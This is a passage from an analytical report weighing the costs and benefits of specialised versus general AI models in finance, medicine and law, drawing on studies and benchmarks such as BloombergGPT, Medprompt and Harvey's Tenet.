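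Building a specialised model probably costs more in staff than in computing. Belitsoft's *Bloomberg's AI is Live. It Just Isn't BloombergGPT* estimates that BloombergGPT's computing cost about $1.3 million, assuming a rate of $1 an hour, and that a core team of about nine people cost another $4.5 million to $7 million over more than two years. These figures are only a rough guide, because Bloomberg hasn't confirmed them and Belitsoft sells custom AI software.

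Failed attempts also cost money. Bloomberg's team abandoned two training runs before the one that worked. That run kept 512 chips busy for 53 days:

512 × 53 × 24 ≈ 650,000 GPU hours

This is only half of the 1.3 million hours that Bloomberg had bought.

Bridgewater hasn't published what its labels, staff or training cost. Here is an invented budget for a similar project at another firm.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
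|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 8,000 documents, 2 minutes each, $150 an hour | $40,000 |
| Computing | Ten training runs of 2,000 GPU hours at $3 | $60,000 |
| Engineers | Two for nine months, $200,000 a year each | $300,000 |
| Validation | Independent testing and documentation | $100,000 |
| Total | | $500,000 |

When a better base model appears, the firm can reuse the labels and much of the code. If the engineers need three months instead of nine, and computing and validation cost the same, the second round comes to $260,000. A firm that did this every year for a model handling 5 million tasks a year would pay 5.2 cents a task for renewal alone.

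A general model has fixed costs too, such as building a search system, writing prompts, licensing data and validating the result. But a specialised model usually has most of the same costs, so they don't affect the comparison much.

### What each task costs

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* lists each model's score and its cost per research question, and the costs vary far more than the scores.

| Model | Kind | Score | Cost per question |
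|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 58.6% | $9.03 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 65.4% | $4.38 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | General | 60.6% | $0.77 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | General | 57.9% | $0.10 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | General | 30.3% | $0.05 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash Fin | Specialised | 54.9% | $0.04 |

Ant Group's finance model was the cheapest model that scored above 50%. Most of that advantage comes from its base model, which cost only a cent more per question. The finance training may have contributed a little, since the trained model used about 30% fewer tokens.

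The cheapest model isn't necessarily the best value. If the scores are treated as the share of correct answers, moving from GLM 5.3 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon costs $4.28 more per question and gains 7.5 correct answers per 100. Each extra correct answer therefore costs about $57, or 23 minutes of an analyst's time at $150 an hour, and replacing a wrong answer on this test could easily take longer. Moving from Ant's finance model to GLM costs only about $2 per extra correct answer, so saving six cents by using the specialised model wouldn't be worth the lost accuracy.

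Bridgewater's trained model had a larger price advantage, costing 13.8 times less to run than the frontier alternative. Su and colleagues attribute this to the model's smaller size. The general model it was built from is also cheap to rent. Vals AI's *Qwen 3 (235B)* (2025) lists $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.88 per million output tokens. At those rates, reading a 2,000-token document and writing 500 tokens about it would cost about a tenth of a cent.

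A firm that runs the model on its own machines also pays for them when they are idle. Eight chips at $3 an hour each cost about $210,000 a year. The same money would buy 4.2 million tasks on a general model at 5 cents each, so a firm with fewer tasks than that would spend less on the general model, even if training had been free.

### An illustrative break-even

Suppose training a specialised model costs $500,000 in total, a general model costs 5 cents a task, and the specialised model is 13.8 times cheaper to run. Only the ratio comes from Bridgewater. The number of tasks needed to recover the $500,000 is:

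fixed cost / (general cost per task − specialised cost per task)

= $500,000 / ($0.05 − $0.0036) ≈ 10.8 million

A firm that processes 10,000 documents a day would need almost three years to break even on the specialised model, while one that processes 100,000 a day would need less than four months. Making the model even cheaper to run would hardly help, because a firm would still need 10 million tasks to break even if the model cost nothing to run.

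The general model's price matters much more. If a firm spent $500,000 training a model that performed like Ant's, it would recover the money after about 115,000 research questions if the alternative was Gemini 4 Argon, but only after 8.3 million if the alternative was GLM 5.3 Flash. The fair comparison is with the cheapest general model that is good enough for the job, though a seller of custom models has an obvious reason to choose the more expensive Gemini.

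### How falling prices change the calculation

This calculation assumes that prices stay fixed, and they have been falling very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by the group Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If that continued, the general model in the example would cost:

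5 cents / 13ᵗ after t years

It would match the specialised model's original price after about a year, when 13ᵗ = 13.8. The specialised model would then have no price advantage unless its own cost had fallen too.

The table shows how many tasks a year the firm would need to recover its $500,000, assuming steady use and smoothly falling prices. The 4.7-fold rate is Roodman and Bye's estimate for a level of performance that models first reached two years earlier.

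| General model's price | Specialised model's cost | Price advantage lasts | Tasks a year needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Indefinitely | Any number, once the total reaches 10.8 million |
| Falls 13-fold a year | Fixed | 12 months | 35 million |
| Falls 4.7-fold a year | Fixed | 20 months | 21 million |
| Falls 13-fold a year | Falls 13-fold a year | Indefinitely | 28 million |

The last row shows the weakest case for training a model to save money. The specialised model is always 13.8 times cheaper, but after a year the general model costs less than 0.4 cents a task, so the specialised model can save very little.

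The 13-fold rate may be too high for financial work. Roodman and Bye used five tests of mathematics, science and games, and prices fell more slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. A reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article that some of the decline may also reflect AI companies selling at a loss. If so, prices could rise again.

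The available evidence from finance suggests that the cost of using AI models is falling fast, at least for modest performance. In the first version of Finance Agent, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% at an average of $3.69 per answer, according to The Decoder. By June 2026, Vals AI listed GPT-5.4 Nano at 47.8% for about one cent on version 1.1. That is a several hundredfold fall, but Vals AI changed the questions, the search tool and the marking between the two versions, so the real fall could be quite different.

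The best performance hasn't become cheaper in the same way. Gemini 4 Argon cost $4.38 per question on the harder second version, more than o3 cost on the first. Su and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 on Bridgewater's tasks but was only slightly more accurate. A firm benefits from falling prices only if it switches to a cheaper model once one is good enough, and each switch means testing the system again.

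### Why the specialised model's cost may fall too

Developers of specialised models can use many of the improvements that make general models cheaper. A firm can move its specialised model to cheaper chips or retrain a smaller base model on the same labels. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

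Ant Group's base models show how quickly this can happen. Ling-2.6-flash, which the company released in April 2026, used 7.4 billion weights for each token, according to CnTechPost's *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-flash, targeting agent workflows* (2026). The finance model that Ant Group built on the next generation uses 5.1 billion, about 31% fewer, although it has more weights in total. Fewer active weights generally mean less computing per token, but a firm benefits only if it retrains on the newer base model, which costs another $260,000 in the invented budget.

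### Why an accuracy advantage may last longer

Competition lowers the price of general models for everyone, but it doesn't give them one firm's private labels. Bridgewater's trained model made 6.5 fewer mistakes per 100 documents than the best frontier model tested. If each mistake costs an investor two minutes at $150 an hour, or $5, the extra accuracy is worth:

0.065 × $5 ≈ 32 cents a document

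That is seven times the running-cost saving in the example, and would repay $500,000 after about 1.5 million documents even if both models were free to run. The cost assigned to each mistake is a guess, and hiding an article about a market crash could cost far more than two minutes of someone's time. But when people have to deal with a model's mistakes, their time will often cost more than the model does.

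In Bridgewater's study, a strong set of labels also made up for an old and fairly weak base model. Qwen3-235B had been released by Alibaba in April 2025, more than a year before the study came out, and Vals AI ranks the original model in the bottom half on each of the five tests it lists.

A specialised model keeps its accuracy advantage only until general models can learn the same thing from other sources. GPT-4 soon overtook BloombergGPT, whose financial training text was mostly public. Training on labels that record one firm's judgement should keep a specialised model ahead for longer, unless a general model can learn that judgement from examples in a prompt.

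### How long financial models have lasted

*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* says that earlier specialised models "often become obsolete shortly after the release of newer LLM generations". Few firms publish when they stop using a model, so most of the evidence comes from release dates and occasional interviews.

When Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT in 2023, its chief technology officer, Shawn Edwards, said the model offered "much higher performance out-of-the-box than custom models for each application", according to The DESK's *BloombergGPT launches*. Three years later, Bloomberg's Wayne Barlow called it a research model in an interview with A-Team Insight. By then, Bloomberg had returned to small custom models, the approach Edwards had expected BloombergGPT to improve on.

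We can't tell from this how long BloombergGPT stayed accurate enough to use, because Barlow's account suggests it never went into a product. According to Belitsoft, one reviewer claimed in 2024 to have used it on Bloomberg's service, but he may have been using a different model. The project still left Bloomberg with trained staff and experience of preparing financial data. David Rosenberg, one of the model's developers, said in 2023 that the team had become more interested in smaller models, partly because the large one needed several chips to run.

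Ant Group has kept renewing its financial models. It announced one in 2023 and said the model beat general models on the company's own test (FF News, *Ant Group Unveils its Financial Large Language Model and Two New Applications*, 2023). Sun (2025) describes its successor, Agentar-Fin-R1, which was ahead of DeepSeek's models on two financial tests in August 2025. Ant Group announced Ling-3.0-flash-Fin 13 months later, in September 2026 (Ant Group, 2026). The company may still use the older models, but a new release every year or two suggests that it doesn't expect one round of training to last long. It already plans larger versions of the latest model.

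Small classifiers seem to go out of date more slowly. Researchers still use versions of FinBERT from 2019 and 2020 as baselines, and a model that only sorts sentences doesn't need new abilities such as searching the web or building spreadsheets. If it becomes less accurate, a firm can retrain it for much less than the $260,000 in the invented budget.

Barlow said that Bloomberg checks each new model against its own internal targets, which is a sensible way to decide when to renew. Another firm could do the same, and retire its specialised model when a general one is accurate enough and the next round of training would cost more than it saves.

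## What happened in medicine and law

Medicine and law, like finance, have strict rules and serious consequences for mistakes, so they help show whether the results in finance are specific to finance. In medicine, specialised models scored higher on exam questions until general ones caught up. In law, the best-known specialist company switched from relying on a custom model to using general ones, then began training its own again in 2026.

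### From Med-PaLM to Medprompt

The first medical language models resembled FinBERT. Developers made BioBERT and ClinicalBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on research papers and hospital notes. According to *PRISM-Consult* (2025), this greatly improved BERT's ability to find medical terms, answer questions and predict patients' risks. PubMedBERT, trained from scratch on biomedical text, did better still on several tests.

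Google built Med-PaLM by instruction-tuning a much larger general model. Its answers were competitive with experts' on MultiMedQA, a collection of medical question sets. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, was one of the leading medical models in 2023.

Late that year, Microsoft researchers overtook it using GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt, introduced in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the method's three parts. First, the system finds solved questions similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote itself. Second, GPT-4 reasons step by step before answering. Third, the system repeats the question with the answer choices in a different order and combines the results, which reduces the effect of any preference for a particular position, such as option B.

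GPT-4 with Medprompt set the best score on all nine MultiMedQA datasets. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, it became the first model to pass 90%, with 27% fewer errors than the best specialised model. If GPT-4's error rate was about 10%, the specialised model's score was roughly:

1 − 0.10 / 0.73 ≈ 86%

The improvement was about four more correct answers per 100. As with GPT-4 and BloombergGPT, the two systems were built on different base models, so the result doesn't show that Google's medical training was useless. Medprompt also needs similar questions with known answers, which are much easier to find for an exam than for a hospital's daily work.

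### Ten medical models against their own bases

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, testing ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, against the general models they were made from. Most of those general models were versions of Meta's Llama 2 or Llama 3. They also tested two medical models that can interpret images.

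Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, so the team chose the prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of format and examples. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate how much of each difference in score could be due to chance. They counted a win for a medical model only if it was better by a statistically significant margin. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that medical models won, tied and lost.

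| Questions | Set-up | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Three examples in the prompt | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes | Three examples in the prompt | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical images | Three examples in the prompt | 6.3 | 81.3 | 12.5 |
| Medical knowledge | Both models fine-tuned on the task | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes | Both models fine-tuned on the task | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

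The second row covers only 30 comparisons, of which the medical models won 8 and lost 17. Some of the losses in the table probably reflect badly formatted answers more than missing knowledge. When the team forced every model to pick one of the listed answer letters, the medical models' loss rate on knowledge questions fell from 38.2% to 14.6%. Their win rate hardly changed, at 11.2%, and nearly three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

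Medical training helped on knowledge questions when the medical and general models were both fine-tuned on the task, but the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. The gain mostly disappeared on clinical notes, which are closer to a doctor's real work.

Jeong and colleagues also showed how a developer could reach a much more favourable conclusion. When they chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and did not account for chance, its win rate on knowledge questions asked without examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. In one case, the best prompts for a medical model and its base model differed mainly in the punctuation around the word "Question". A bank reading a supplier's comparison should ask who chose the prompts.

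The study provides little evidence about training on a hospital's own records, because much of its medical training text came from public research papers that the base models may already have seen. Another limitation is that Llama 3 is now an old model, although the finance results suggest that training on public text would help a stronger model less.

### Records, scans and heart traces

The case for specialised medical models is stronger where the data aren't ordinary prose. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) cites research in which specialised clinical models beat much larger ones on many tasks that use patient records. It also cites studies in which AI systems used electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to detect a weak left ventricle and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

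A patient's record resembles a bank customer's payment history, with thousands of dated measurements and some text. *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) proposes using separate networks for the measurements and the text, then combining the results in a language model. The researchers expected this to work better than turning everything into text. Nubank's results with payments written out as text support that expectation.

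*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour between models. A general model interprets the patient's history and splits up the problem, specialised models handle scans and body signals, and clinicians take part in the decision. *PRISM-Consult* goes further and recommends a small model for each hospital service, because cardiology and psychiatry use different vocabularies and have different amounts of time to decide.

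These designs are reasonable, but the evidence for them is less direct than a comparison between a specialised model and the general model it was built from. Working with images doesn't guarantee a specialised model an advantage either. The two medical image models that Jeong and colleagues tested performed almost the same as the general models they were built from. Both had learned mainly from published papers and textbooks, while a model that detects heart disease can learn from recordings whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed.

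### Harvey's changes of course

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, began with a specialised model. Its founders told LawSites (2024) that neither fine-tuning a model such as GPT-4 nor retrieval was enough for legal research. OpenAI therefore trained a custom model for the company, starting with Delaware court decisions and then adding the rest of US case law, about 10 billion tokens in all. The reason given at the time was that general models could reason well but lacked legal knowledge.

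In *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach on a larger scale, training two legal models on more than 540 billion tokens of legal text, compared with BloombergGPT's 363 billion tokens of financial text. The models beat earlier open-weight models on LegalBench-Instruct, a set of legal reasoning tasks. Both the legal text and the size and quality of the base models contributed to that lead.

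By May 2025, Harvey was adding general models from Anthropic and Google to those from OpenAI. Harvey (2025) reported that seven models, once adapted to its software, beat the system it had tested less than a year earlier. No single model was best at everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at drafting but weak on the rules on hearsay (which govern when a court may consider out-of-court statements). Grupen (2026) added in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* that using several suppliers makes the service more resilient.

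Then, in August 2026, Harvey announced Tenet, a specialised model made from the open-weight Kimi K3. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a Harvey speaker says the company returned to training because open-weight models had become competitive. Such training hadn't been worthwhile before, according to the speaker, because the next general model soon absorbed the gains. Competitive open-weight models give Harvey a strong starting point, but they don't explain why the next general model won't absorb the gains again.

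### What legal training added

Harvey trained Tenet with reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated assignments. Each had a short request from a partner, a file of client documents and a list of points that good work must contain. Another language model marked the results against the list. Harvey used public, synthetic and specially commissioned material, and no customer data.

*Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, gives results for Thomson Reuters' own model, Thomson, which was built from Qwen3.5-397B. The table compares some of the companies' trained models with the base models they started from.

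| Trained by | Base model | Test | Base | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Kimi K3 | Legal assignments, every requirement met | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| Harvey | Kimi K3 | Hard professional reasoning | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| Harvey | GLM-5.2 | Checking documents before a merger | 46.1% | 60.1% |
| Thomson Reuters | Qwen3.5-397B | Average of ten legal tests | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| Thomson Reuters | Qwen3.5-397B | Coding | 43.9% | 39.9% |

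The first row comes from Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, which summarises an account by Fireworks AI, Harvey's training partner. The test has 120 private assignments, so the trained model completed about eleven more than the base model. Harvey wrote the test and built the training assignments in the same form. It took the base model's score from Vals AI's leaderboard instead of running both models itself. On a separate test of 50 contract assignments, the reported 20% improvement is two percentage points, or one assignment.

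The software around the model can matter as much as training. On the corporate law part of APEX-Agents, Kimi K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% when Harvey ran the model in Harvey's own software, before any legal training. The merger result is more convincing evidence for training because both versions of GLM-5.2 used the same software, and the training corrected a specific fault: the model had delegated too little of the reading.

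Tenet hardly improved on the hard reasoning questions, which don't involve long tasks. Similarly, gains in finance were modest on exams, but Ant Group's model improved greatly on multi-step research. In both fields, practice at long tasks seems to help models more than training on more text.

Thomson improved on all ten legal tests, by 1.6 to 15.1 points. However, its average of 78.4% was almost the same as the 78.1% scored by GLM-5.2, a newer general model. Legal training raised an older base model to a level that general models reached within months, as often happened with finance training. Thomson Reuters says the computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole programme cost about $40 million, most of it for research and engineering that it can reuse.

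The company also asked experts to compare answers without knowing which system had written them. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson's answers 57% of the time and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 33% of the time, with the rest tied. But Thomson could search the company's licensed legal databases, while GPT-5.6 Sol could search only the web. A law firm choosing between the two products might not care why Thomson did better, but the reason matters to a firm thinking of training its own model, because buying access to a database could provide much of the benefit.

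### Tests of legal research

Independent results also suggest that the main advantage of legal products is their databases. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT with three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and with practising lawyers who didn't use generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing their source.

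ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources. Citations made up 40% of the overall score, so that advantage was worth 2.4 points. Overall, the four AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

The lawyers' short answers may have cost them marks, because the marking guides rewarded completeness. The market leaders were also absent from the study, and companies could withdraw their products before publication, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. An older study, *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, did test leading products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4 but still too often for a court filing.

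Vals AI collected the answers for its comparison in July 2025, so the products have probably changed a good deal since. General models still fall well short of full marks on most of its newer tests. On *Legal Research Bench*, the best score in November 2026 was 55.8%, by Gemini 4 Carbon. On *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a revised version of Harvey's test of legal assignments, Gemini 4 Argon led in October with 27.1%. Kimi K3, the model Tenet is built on, scored 12.9%. If legal training again added nine points, Tenet would reach about 22%, still behind the best general model.

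Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual requirements on that test, even though it fully completed only about a quarter of the assignments. Harvey's assignments have about 50 requirements on average. If failures were independent, the chance of meeting all 50 would be:

0.963⁵⁰ ≈ 15%

The actual figure is higher, so the failures must cluster in some assignments. A partner would still have to correct almost three-quarters of the drafts, though often only in a few places.

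### Why the professions differ

The table lists the differences most likely to affect whether specialised training helps.

| | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public material | Company filings, textbooks | Research papers, guidelines | Statutes, court decisions |
| Private material | Loans, payments, investors' choices | Patient records | Client files, licensed databases |
| Ways to check an answer | Recalculation, later defaults | Later tests and outcomes | Citations, lawyers' review |
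| Dependence on local rules | High for tax and accounting | Lower for biology, higher for treatment rules | Very high |
| Data other than text | Tables, payments, prices | Scans, body signals, test results | Little |

Whether specialised training helps seems to depend largely on how public the material is. Training on medical papers added little to models whose original training data probably included many of them, just as BloombergGPT's mostly public text gave it no lasting lead. Private material is a better reason to train a model, but law firms can often have the model retrieve it instead. As a test of training, Harvey had a small Qwen model memorise a collection of invented client files. The model completed nearly 10% more search tasks and used 58% fewer tokens, because it no longer had to reread the files for every question. A real firm that did this would risk leaking one client's information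 to another.

The form of the data probably matters even more. Specialised models have their clearest advantages on payments data in finance and appear to have them on patient records and body signals in medicine. Law has almost no comparable data, so a law firm has less reason than a bank or hospital to keep a separate model for it.

Local rules are a weaker argument for specialised products than one might expect. In Vals AI's 2025 study, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction, but ChatGPT's score didn't fall. The study had only 14 such questions, and ChatGPT could search the whole web, while some legal products searched only their own databases. A specialised product that covers one state well may be a poor choice for a client who operates in several.

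How easily a model's output can be checked has more effect on how a firm can train the model than on whether it should. No program can decide whether a legal memo is persuasive, but Harvey turned a law partner's expectations into dozens of yes-or-no requirements and trained on those. A bank could do the same for credit memos. This approach is harder to use in medicine, because a treatment that meets every item on a doctor's list can still fail, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without it.
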